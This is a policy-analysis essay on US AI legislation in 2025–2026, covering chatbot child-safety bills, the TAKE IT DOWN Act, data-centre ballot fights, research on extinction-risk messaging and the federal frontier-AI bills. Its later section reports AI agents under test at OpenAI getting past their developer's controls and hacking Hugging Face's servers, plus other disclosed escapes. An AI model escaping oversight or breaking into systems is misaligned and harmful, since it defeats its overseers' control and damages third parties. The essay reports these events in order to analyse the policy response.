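The two decisions closely resemble Newsom's decisions on the frontier bills. He vetoed AB 1064 and SB 1047, which would have kept a product off the market until its developer could show that it was safe enough, and signed SB 243 and SB 53, which mostly require procedures and disclosure. Several child-safety groups had withdrawn their support for SB 243 because they thought late amendments had weakened it too much. Bereaved parents made the problem hard to deny, but they did not persuade Newsom to sign the stricter bill.

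### The GUARD Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban companion chatbots for anyone under 18, require companies to check users' ages, and make it a crime to offer some chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves or draw them into sexual conversations.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22 to 0 on April 30, 2026, with several of the parents in the room. Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* attributes the vote to the families' accounts and quotes Hawley complaining about "vociferous last-minute lobbying" by the industry.

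The lobbyists did not stop the bill, but senators narrowed it before they voted. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) lists the changes:

- Companies would have to check ages only for companion chatbots, instead of for AI systems generally.
- The ban on sexual conversations with minors no longer covered a company merely because its chatbot posed a risk of having them.
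- A chatbot would have to say that it is not human at the start of a conversation, but no longer every 30 minutes.
- The maximum fine rose to $250,000 per offence.

The Software and Information Industry Association still opposed the bill, saying that collecting identity documents on a large scale would threaten privacy and free speech. Senator Alex Padilla of California voted yes but also had doubts about the data's security. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that important definitions were still unclear after the changes, according to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots* (2026).

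In June the sponsor of the House version was still trying to get a committee to schedule it, and there is no known floor vote in either chamber as of late November. Ted Cruz introduced a competing bill built around family accounts that parents manage. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes another, the SAFE KIDS Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in June.

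In August a Senate committee approved four more bills on children's safety online, some of which covered chatbots. The House had already passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The Senate committee sent one of its four bills, the Kids Online Safety Act, to the floor unanimously, according to Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). Senators first introduced that bill in February 2022 with the backing of grieving parents, and the full Senate passed a version 91 to 3 in 2024, but it is still not law. Meanwhile, states have been writing their own rules, as PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) describes.

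### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress has passed one law in response to people harmed by AI, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used AI to make fake nude pictures of her and sent them to other students. Some of the images stayed on Snapchat for months, until the office of Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, intervened. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the bill in June 2024, and President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025.

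The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate pictures of someone without their consent, including AI-generated fakes. Platforms must remove the pictures within 48 hours of a valid request. Melania Trump campaigned for it, and Meta, Google, Microsoft, TikTok and Snap supported it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that platforms would delete lawful material to avoid penalties, but only two House members voted no.

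The large platforms had little reason to oppose the act, because many already removed such images and the criminal penalties apply to the people who post them. The act imposes no duty on the developers of the models that make the images.

### Time, votes and opposition

| Bill | Time from introduction to decision | Result | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TAKE IT DOWN Act** | 11 months | Signed | House 409–2; Senate unanimous |
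| **SB 243 (chatbots)** | 8 months | Signed | Assembly 59–1; Senate 33–3 |
| **AB 1064 (chatbots)** | 8 months | Vetoed | Passed both houses |
| **GUARD Act** | Over a year so far | Pending | Committee 22–0 |
| **SB 1047 (frontier)** | 8 months | Vetoed | Assembly 48–16; Senate 30–9 |
| **SB 53 (frontier)** | 9 months | Signed | Senate 37–0 on an earlier version |
| **RAISE Act (frontier)** | 9 months | Signed after a rewrite | Assembly 119–22; Senate 58–1 |
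| **Illinois SB 315 (frontier)** | 8 weeks from the new text | Signed | House 110–0; Senate 52–5 |

The times are weak evidence of each campaign's strength, because California must decide most bills by October, whatever their subject. Congress has no such deadline, and there the bill with the lightest requirements for technology companies passed while the stricter ones stalled. Eight bills are also far too few for a statistical comparison.

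Bills with identifiable victims drew almost no opposing votes, but SB 53 and the Illinois frontier bill also passed some votes unanimously, so a bill without such victims can pass unanimously if its duties are light enough. A bill's requirements seem to explain the companies' response better than whether it had identifiable victims. They supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the Illinois bill but fought AB 1064 and SB 1047, and only the first bill in each pair had such victims.

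### Opposition to data centres

A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city. Its neighbours complain about noise, water and the loss of farmland, and many people fear they will pay for the new power lines through their electricity bills. The neighbours know which company wants to build and where, and they can go to the meeting where officials decide. Each of them also has more to lose from one site than an average citizen has from a slight change in a distant risk, so Mancur Olson's free-rider problem is less severe. Cambridge residents had a similar reason to attend the 1976 hearing on Harvard's laboratory.

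Companies have often withdrawn under this pressure. In September 2025 Google dropped a plan to build on more than 400 acres in Indianapolis as the city council prepared to vote on it. The following month Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, but said it would look for another one nearby. Groups that track the disputes estimate that local opposition blocked or delayed more than $150 billion of planned construction in 2025. That total probably overstates the effect, because it includes projects that were only delayed, and a developer may abandon a project for several reasons or build it elsewhere.

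On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts differ slightly. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that found 44 successful restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) gives Ballotpedia's figures for the whole year, when 46 of 47 decided measures went against developers. All three sources report that the industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents.

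Headlines about towns banning data centres overstated the result, because many measures only cap a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, or last for a limited time, such as 180 days. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts at least six places that voted for outright bans. One of the strictest measures, in Kansas, bars for ten years any site that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it. Voters in Arkansas and North Dakota were due to vote on more measures in December.

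Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, attributes the results to worries about electricity costs and local control. In Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), campaigners said that technology companies and their allies had outspent them by about 100 to 1. That figure is the campaigners' own, but the spending did not save the projects. The 41 places are not typical of the country, because citizens had started more than half of the measures themselves, which they would mostly do where opposition was already strong. But national polls also show opposition. A survey in August found that 75 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community.

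Data centres also came up in races for higher office. Sherrod Brown, whose 2024 defeat had become a warning about super PAC money, won back a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". A professor who had polled Ohioans about data centres cautioned against crediting Brown's win to the issue, and one national poll of midterm voters covered AI and data centres in a single question.

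### Protests about extinction

The largest protest organised by PauseAI, an international group that campaigns against extinction risk, drew about 300 people in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures against a proposed data centre, and the developer dropped the project.

Joining a march takes more effort than signing a petition, so these numbers aren't a fair measure of support. A fairer comparison is between petitions, where the extinction campaign has much larger numbers. More than 100,000 people signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until the public supports it and scientists agree that it can be done safely. But the signers live all over the world, so a typical legislator represents only a handful of them. A council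 member in Pennsylvania may need the votes of the 1,800 people who signed a local petition.

Some advocates win support without a visible affected group. ControlAI, a small campaign group in Britain, has persuaded more than a hundred members of Parliament and the House of Lords to support binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, mainly by briefing them in person. Politicians risk little by giving such support, though, and Britain has yet to pass a frontier AI law.

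### Which messages get attention

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, tested whether stories get legislators' attention better than facts do. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, they emailed the offices of more than 7,300 state legislators, nearly all of those in the country. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, assigned each office at random to one of six messages, which combined three types of content with two themes:

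| | Theme: technological competition | Theme: ethics |
|---|---|---|
| **Story** | For example, the race between the United States and China | For example, the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error |
| **Expert information** | Facts and a fact sheet | Facts and a fact sheet |
| **Control** | Background on the think tank | Background on the think tank |

They measured whether anyone in the office clicked a link, registered for a webinar that December or attended it. Compared with the control messages, stories raised engagement by 34 per cent and expert information by 28 per cent. The difference between the two was too small to show that stories work better. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) rounds the effect of stories to 30 per cent. The two themes did equally well in both parties.

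These are relative increases, so if 10 per cent of offices had responded to the control message, about 13 per cent would have responded to a story. An aide may have opened the email, and clicks and webinar registrations do not show whether the legislator later supported a bill. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of a victim, because one of the stories was about competition with China. Plain expert information did nearly as well as the stories, which gives some encouragement to advocates who have no victims to cite.

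Psychologists have tested more directly how people respond to individual victims. In one experiment, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people $5 for completing a survey and then asked them to donate some of it to Save the Children. People who read about one hungry seven-year-old in Mali, named Rokia, gave an average of $2.38. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Those who saw both gave $1.43, which suggested that adding the statistics weakened the story's appeal.

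Later studies have found little or no effect. When Lee and Feeley (2016) combined the available experiments, they found an average correlation of 0.05 between seeing an identified victim and helping, which would explain about a quarter of 1 per cent of the variation in how much people help. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated two of the 2007 experiments with about a thousand people and found no effect (partial eta squared, the share of variation explained, was 0.000). The replication is not conclusive, because its participants only said what they would give, whereas the original participants gave real money. However, it was larger than the original, and the researchers also found signs that journals had tended to publish positive results.

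The parents' influence in Congress probably has little to do with this effect. A donor reads about Rokia once and never meets her, but Garcia and the Raines could hold politicians to account by returning for every hearing, talking to reporters and watching each senator vote.

### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Some critics of the AI safety movement argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. If they are right, campaigners for the parents would have a reason to avoid working closely with the movement. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each person read five headlines and short summaries about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or read nothing.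 They then rated how likely or serious various outcomes were.

In the third and largest experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. They did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophes whichever headlines they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which supports the critics. But that result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons, and the third experiment did not reproduce it.

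The experiments measured people's opinions just after they had read a few headlines. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, they did not test what happens in institutions, where time and money are limited. Voters can worry about both biological weapons and chatbots, but a committee that uses its only AI hearing to discuss biological weapons has none left for chatbots.

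Extinction seems to be a poor subject for recruiting the public. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers note that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until stories about suicides appeared in August 2025. They work for advocacy organisations and a campaign agency and want to reduce catastrophic risks, so they had no obvious motive to find that extinction messages fail.

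Extinction also came last in a trial of 3,467 British adults by Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest. It scored 14 on an index of people's willingness to act, compared with 58 for job losses and 100 for environmental harm.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns about everyday harms will create demand for laws that also reduce AI's catastrophic risks, but their message test does not show this. Someone who writes to a senator about chatbots and children may be satisfied once Congress passes a law on that issue alone.

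### What an alliance brings

Allies with visible grievances helped the frontier AI laws in 2025. Child-safety groups and performers opposed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and parents' groups backed SB 53. IAPP's *Age, content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots* described growing common ground between child-safety and AI safety advocates after the September hearing.

Encode and Secure AI Project, two AI safety groups that sponsored SB 53, have lobbied in Republican states for laws that protect children and reduce severe risks from advanced AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. In Nebraska they hired lobbyists within days of each other. When groups combine the two causes, opponents can present child protection as cover for another agenda, as the article's headline shows. A spokesman for Secure AI Project replied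 that it works with legislators of both parties and that the public overwhelmingly supports such laws.

Utah's HB 286 combined child-protection duties with measures against catastrophic AI risk. The child-protection duties were not enough to save the bill, which the White House helped to defeat, though one failure in one legislature proves little. Opponents can also split such an alliance by meeting only the parents' demands, as Cruz tried to do by offering to exempt children's online safety laws from the moratorium.

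When a visible group wins a law, the law usually addresses that group's own complaint. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, SB 243 and the GUARD Act would do nothing about a model that helped someone make a biological weapon. The parents aren't to blame for this, since they asked for protection for children. But advocates who use their time and contacts on such a law may have less of both left for a frontier bill.

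The interests of data-centre neighbours are even further from those of frontier safety advocates. A 25-megawatt cap does not regulate how a developer tests its models, and a company can satisfy many residents by paying for its own power supply. If enough places refused data centres, the shortage of computing power might slow AI development, which some safety advocates would welcome. But companies can build elsewhere, and the National Law Review predicts that the limits will make existing sites more valuable, benefiting their owners. Safety groups that joined the neighbours might also lose the support of Anthropic, their most important corporate ally, which needs data centres as much as its rivals do.

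Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* suggests learning from climate campaigners, who linked a distant danger to familiar problems such as traffic pollution. That worked partly because burning less petrol reduces both climate change and pollution. Checking users' ages does not reduce catastrophic AI risk.

Independent testing is the closest thing to a shared remedy in AI policy. Witnesses at the September hearing asked for safety tests for chatbots, and frontier safety advocates also want outside checks. Torney (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*, told senators that companies' terms of service create legal uncertainty for independent researchers who test chatbots. A law protecting these researchers could help research on both children's safety and weapons risks.

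Two weeks after the hearing, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a separate bill that would make developers submit their most advanced systems to a federal testing programme. The parents may have added some urgency, but the two senators had been proposing AI rules together since 2023. They kept the testing programme out of the GUARD Act, so senators could vote unanimously to protect children from chatbots without deciding whether anyone should test frontier models.

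## Congress after the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. In September, a researcher left Anthropic, warning that AI might kill everyone, and the heads of several leading developers said the industry should slow down. Dozens of members of Congress then called for laws on the most capable models. They included Senator Ted Cruz, who a year earlier had tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Congress had not enacted any such law by early December.

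These events were almost the kind of shock that opens a policy window. But nobody had died, the most detailed federal proposal was only weeks old when the attack happened, and the president did not want a law.

### Advocacy before the incidents

The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington advocacy group, spent two years preparing Congress for a crisis. It wrote a model law that would have required licences for the most powerful AI systems and independent audits. Its staff urged Congress to pass the law immediately but did not really expect it to. They mainly wanted legislators to know about the proposal before something went wrong, a strategy that fits John Kingdon's account of policy windows.

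By its own count, the group held 406 meetings with congressional aides and eight briefings, which reached more than 150 aides. In three cases, an office accepted the group's changes to a draft bill. Its director guessed that an average aide could spare 20 to 30 minutes a year for AI, so the group spent much of its effort explaining the subject to people who had never thought about it.

The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025, more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* attributes the closure to a lack of funding. When the group was 30 days from closing, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, had appealed for donations, saying that its work was going well but traditional donors would not pay for more of it. In the center's last normal week, according to its *AI Policy Weekly #77*, an employee finished estimating what the model law would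 cost government and companies.

One former employee came to think that the center's own mistakes had played a large part in the donors' refusal. It had hired too quickly, some people did not suit their jobs, and two founding members left early amid disagreements about strategy. The employee also blamed donors for preferring research to lobbying, and gave a rough estimate that less than 3 per cent of AI safety spending went to direct advocacy. Donors had some reason for caution, since clumsy lobbying can tie a cause to one party or help pass a bad law. Some outsiders suspected that large donors' financial ties to AI companies made them reluctant, but offered no evidence that this had affected the decision.

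Other groups, including Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, kept their funding, so donors had not given up on advocacy altogether. Both groups also work on present harms, whereas the center put catastrophic risk first. The center may have lost its funding because it was badly run or because donors thought its message was too alarming.

Members of Congress already had many different worries about AI in the spring of 2026. At a House roundtable in April, AP reported, they brought up government data in chatbots, fake pornography, military use and electricity. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered that he did not think AI would kill us, but he wanted the government to fund serious safety research.

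On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft set the same thresholds for catastrophic risk as SB 53 and would have required licensed auditors to check large developers every six months. It would also have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models.

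Responses to the draft focused mostly on its ban on state rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, both objected to the ban, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including the California Democrat Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

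### The Hugging Face attack as a focusing event

The attack on Hugging Face took place between July 11 and 13. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes hundreds of agents coordinating and using the internet to get into the company's systems.

The incident met most of Thomas Birkland's criteria for a focusing event. It was sudden, and unusual when the news broke, although disclosures of other escapes soon made such incidents look less rare. Legislators and the public learned at about the same time, in the week of July 20, that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The agents had got past a leading developer's controls and broken into another company, which also showed that greater harm was possible.

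The remaining criterion is that the harm be concentrated in one place or community. The attack meets it only in a narrow sense, because it injured one company, Hugging Face. An oil spill harms fishermen and coastal towns, and their members of Congress can speak for them. Hugging Face could complain or go to court, but there were no bereaved parents to testify at a hearing. As after the accident at Three Mile Island, people who feared a catastrophe could say the country had been lucky, while others could point out that nobody was hurt. A columnist complained in the Los Angeles Times that most people were treating the attack as a "giant oopsie" (*This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, 2026).

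On July 23, within days of the news, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which sets safety rules for developers, and Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Obernolte and Trahan had published in June, so the attack cannot have inspired most of it. As with the drug laws of 1938 and 1962, the shock drew attention to legislation already in progress.

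Other proposals addressed the July attack more directly. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, cited it when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would ask a federal standards agency to write guidance on how organisations should track and control AI agents. Two more bills, one from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and one from Trahan, would make developers and operators liable when their agents hack somebody. Such laws might prevent another attack like July's, but they would do little about a model that explained how to make a biological weapon.

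### A resignation and a call to slow down

The tone in Congress changed most noticeably in the second week of September, about seven weeks after the bills appeared. Rozen (2026) reports in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, partly because his colleagues in the industry sincerely thought AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts spread quickly online.

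Several legislators responded on Wednesday, September 9. Cruz said on a television talk show, "This is scary stuff." Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a federal AI agency like those for nuclear power and aviation. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session of Congress on AI. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, invited colleagues to a private briefing on the risks, to be held the following week.

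Legislators were still thinking about the Hugging Face attack. On the same day, Hawley told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the attack, and Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat, wrote to the company with questions. Nobody can say how legislators would have reacted to Coxon if the attack had not happened first. The attack and Coxon's claims probably made each other more convincing, since the attack showed that developers could lose control of their systems and Coxon said that people inside the companies feared much worse.

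Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, exaggerated when he told the newspaper that most politicians had now heard from a researcher for the first time. Well-known AI scientists had testified to a Senate subcommittee in 2023. But Coxon had just left a leading developer and was describing what his colleagues believed, so legislators could treat him as a witness rather than an outside expert with a forecast.

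Coxon's warning was evidence that people who build AI are sincerely afraid, but not that they are right, and it offered no incident that a committee could investigate. His critics mostly attacked his motives rather than these weaknesses. Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that support liberal causes and have some ties to Anthropic staff. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports President Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

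On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to develop AI more slowly. He feared that a group of agents might take over "the entire internet" within six to 12 months, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with his call, and AI-related shares fell around the world the next Monday.

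Catastrophic risk was harder to dismiss as science fiction, as opponents of SB 1047 had done in 2024, once the people with the most to gain from AI were describing the danger themselves. But their calls to slow down did not mean they would accept any particular bill. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that "the AI policy window is open, for now" and that the company intended to use it. Companies including OpenAI had privately warned against steps they considered too burdensome.

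Advocacy groups tried to use the same moment. On September 16 a coalition wrote to the Senate's leaders, citing both the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers. The signatories to the letter, published by ARI (2026), as Americans for Responsible Innovation calls itself, included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They asked for three things:

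- safety standards that the government sets and enforces, instead of standards that companies write for themselves;
- compulsory, independent evaluations of models before companies use them internally as well as before release;
- a federal minimum that leaves states free to go further.

The first demand went well beyond the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which mostly hold developers to their own published promises.

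### Five federal proposals

The proposals that received the most attention differ on who could halt a model and what would happen to state laws. The table draws mainly on Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Details of the Senate draft come from news reports, including Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), that rely on unnamed sources.

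| | Main duties | Power to halt a model | State laws | Backers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | Risk plans, incident reports and independent audits, with more for larger developers | Commerce secretary, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Original would replace state frontier laws; reworked version would override only weaker ones | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and other members of both parties | In a House committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
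| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Keep a technical means of shutting systems down | Homeland Security secretary, after certain catastrophic incidents | No override reported | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Introduced July 23; no floor vote |
| **Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune draft** | Take reasonable precautions against harm and test models with government experts | Federal government could block unsafe models | Would override state AI laws | Senators Amy Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R) and John Thune (R) | Still a draft in mid-October; no introduction known |
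| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** | Never build or release superintelligence | Pauses all advanced development until a new federal agency exists | No override reported | Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D), Khanna (D) | Announced in September; no floor vote |
| **Anthropic's draft** | Testing, published safety plans, outside evaluators and incident reports | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Anthropic; no sponsor in Congress known | Private draft, made public October 16 |

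The Senate draft began as a bill that Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Klobuchar introduced in 2023. The new version would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This duty of care resembles the "reasonable care" standard in SB 1047. Gold (2026) reported on September 10 in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill the following week, but it was still a draft five weeks later.

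Anthropic's version gives the government the narrowest power to stop a model. Officials would have to persuade a judge that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds, which are 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no disclosed incident has done harm on that scale. The Hugging Face attack would therefore probably not have justified an order unless officials could show that something much worse was about to follow.

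Anthropic had a recent reason to want a judge involved. In June the administration had used export controls to make the company suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal agency from doing this again. A judge could also protect a developer from an official with a grudge or a political motive, which matters because the Pentagon had banned Anthropic in February. But officials who saw an agent spreading through other companies' computers might have only hours to act, and having to assemble evidence for a court first would delay them.

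Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. That bill would let the commerce secretary order a developer to stop building, releasing or internally using a model. The secretary is a political appointee, so a president who thought the danger was invented could leave the power unused.

The sides are much closer on audits. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said both the large developers and the safety groups supported disclosure, transparency and third-party audits. Only a year earlier, California's legislators had dropped audits from SB 53 to win over opponents. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic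 quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, but an evaluator that wanted another contract would still have a reason to be lenient.

The most divisive issue is preemption, or whether a federal law should override state laws. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless Congress passed a strong federal law. Its draft bill would replace state laws, which is consistent with that position only if the bill is strong enough. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, most Democrats resist giving up state laws in exchange for a federal one.

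Trahan has been revising the FRONTIER Act to appeal to those Democrats. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also require companies to disclose and audit work in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. The changes would gain her support among Democrats but might lose her the Republicans who wanted one national rule, and she would still need some of them in the Senate.

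### Committees and the calendar

Obernolte and Trahan split their June draft into separate bills. If they had introduced it as one bill, as many as eight House committees could have claimed a part of it. Eleven bills on subjects such as research and training cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

The safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act. Splitting the package let the easier parts advance, but it separated the provisions on catastrophic risk from the popular ones that might have helped them pass. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". He hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a recombined package in December.

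Supporters of the frontier bills had little time. The House met for only one more week after Amodei's essay, then recessed until after the November elections. On September 16 Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel the break and vote on AI safeguards, but the House left as planned. When members returned in November, a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and suspected smuggling of chips to China took up much of their attention. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip export limits to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. The frontier bills had no similar route to passage, and any that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

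Some Democrats want a special committee on AI to get around these divisions. Lieu and Bill Foster of Illinois discussed one with Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, before the election, and Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed one in the Senate. In November some incoming Democratic chairs of House committees lobbied against it because a new panel would take issues away from their own. Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee, challenged Chuck Schumer for the Senate Democratic leadership and lost on December 1.

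The committee leaders were protecting their own power, but they also had a reasonable argument against another panel. Special committees often have no authority to send bills to the floor, and earlier AI working groups in Congress had produced road maps but no laws. Another panel might add hearings while a large bill would still have to go through all eight committees.

### What the midterm elections showed

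Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC News exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. Advocates have since quoted the combined figure of 56 per cent.

The question covered AI and data centres together, so the answers cannot show how many of these people were worried about a catastrophe. A voter in Ohio whose electricity bill had risen and a voter in California who feared rogue AI agents would have given the same answer. Journalists have interpreted the result differently. Lau and colleagues write that voters seem to have given legislators a mandate on AI policy, while Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report the same percentages as a finding about data centres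 alone.

Voters can also name as many major factors as they like, but when NBC asked before the election for the single most important issue facing the country, only 3 per cent chose AI data centres. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that this figure is misleading, since almost nobody would have named them in 2024 and many voters who put the cost of living first blame data centres for high electricity prices. But if those voters were concerned about electricity prices, the vote was even less of a mandate on frontier models. Reason also notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, perhaps because Republicans had turned against the projects too.

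A survey of 1,000 adults in August gives some idea of what lies behind the opposition. The researchers, writing in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, asked people to explain their views in their own words:

| Reason given | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Noise and other effects on quality of life | 15% |
| Distrust of AI or the AI industry | 13% |
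| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Utility bills mattered less here than Reason's account suggests, although people may mention costs less often unprompted. The 13 per cent who distrusted AI come closest to a constituency for frontier safety laws, but they would include people who simply dislike technology companies. When AP and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked Americans about AI directly in a September poll, 64 per cent said it was developing too fast. Advocates can use that result, but people might want AI to slow down because of jobs, schools or deepfakes rather than catastrophic risks.

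The election changed who will write the bills. Thune will lose control of the Senate's schedule, and Republicans such as Cruz will no longer chair committees, so advocates who spent the autumn working with Republicans on the Senate draft will need new allies. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, will enter the House with proposals for independently verified safety standards and whistleblower protections. Abdul El-Sayed, the incoming Democratic senator from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and AI that designs its own successors. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that super PACs favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories, which may make other members less afraid of them.

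### The president's opposition and the voluntary accord

President Trump dismissed the September warnings, calling the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and asking when an industry's leaders had ever demanded regulation that would bankrupt them. He had earlier said he favoured kill switches, so he might sign a narrow bill, but he would probably veto a broad one.

Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 31 Republicans in a full House and 11 in the Senate. Four Republican senators could be enough to get a bill past a filibuster and send it to Trump, but far too few to override his veto. Baumgartner and colleagues found that challengers rarely win when the administration defends the status quo, which applies especially here.

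On September 29, Trump and six technology executives (Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia) signed a White House accord as an alternative. Under the accord, internal and external auditors are to assess the safety of AI systems. It is voluntary, and Trump has described his approach as "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

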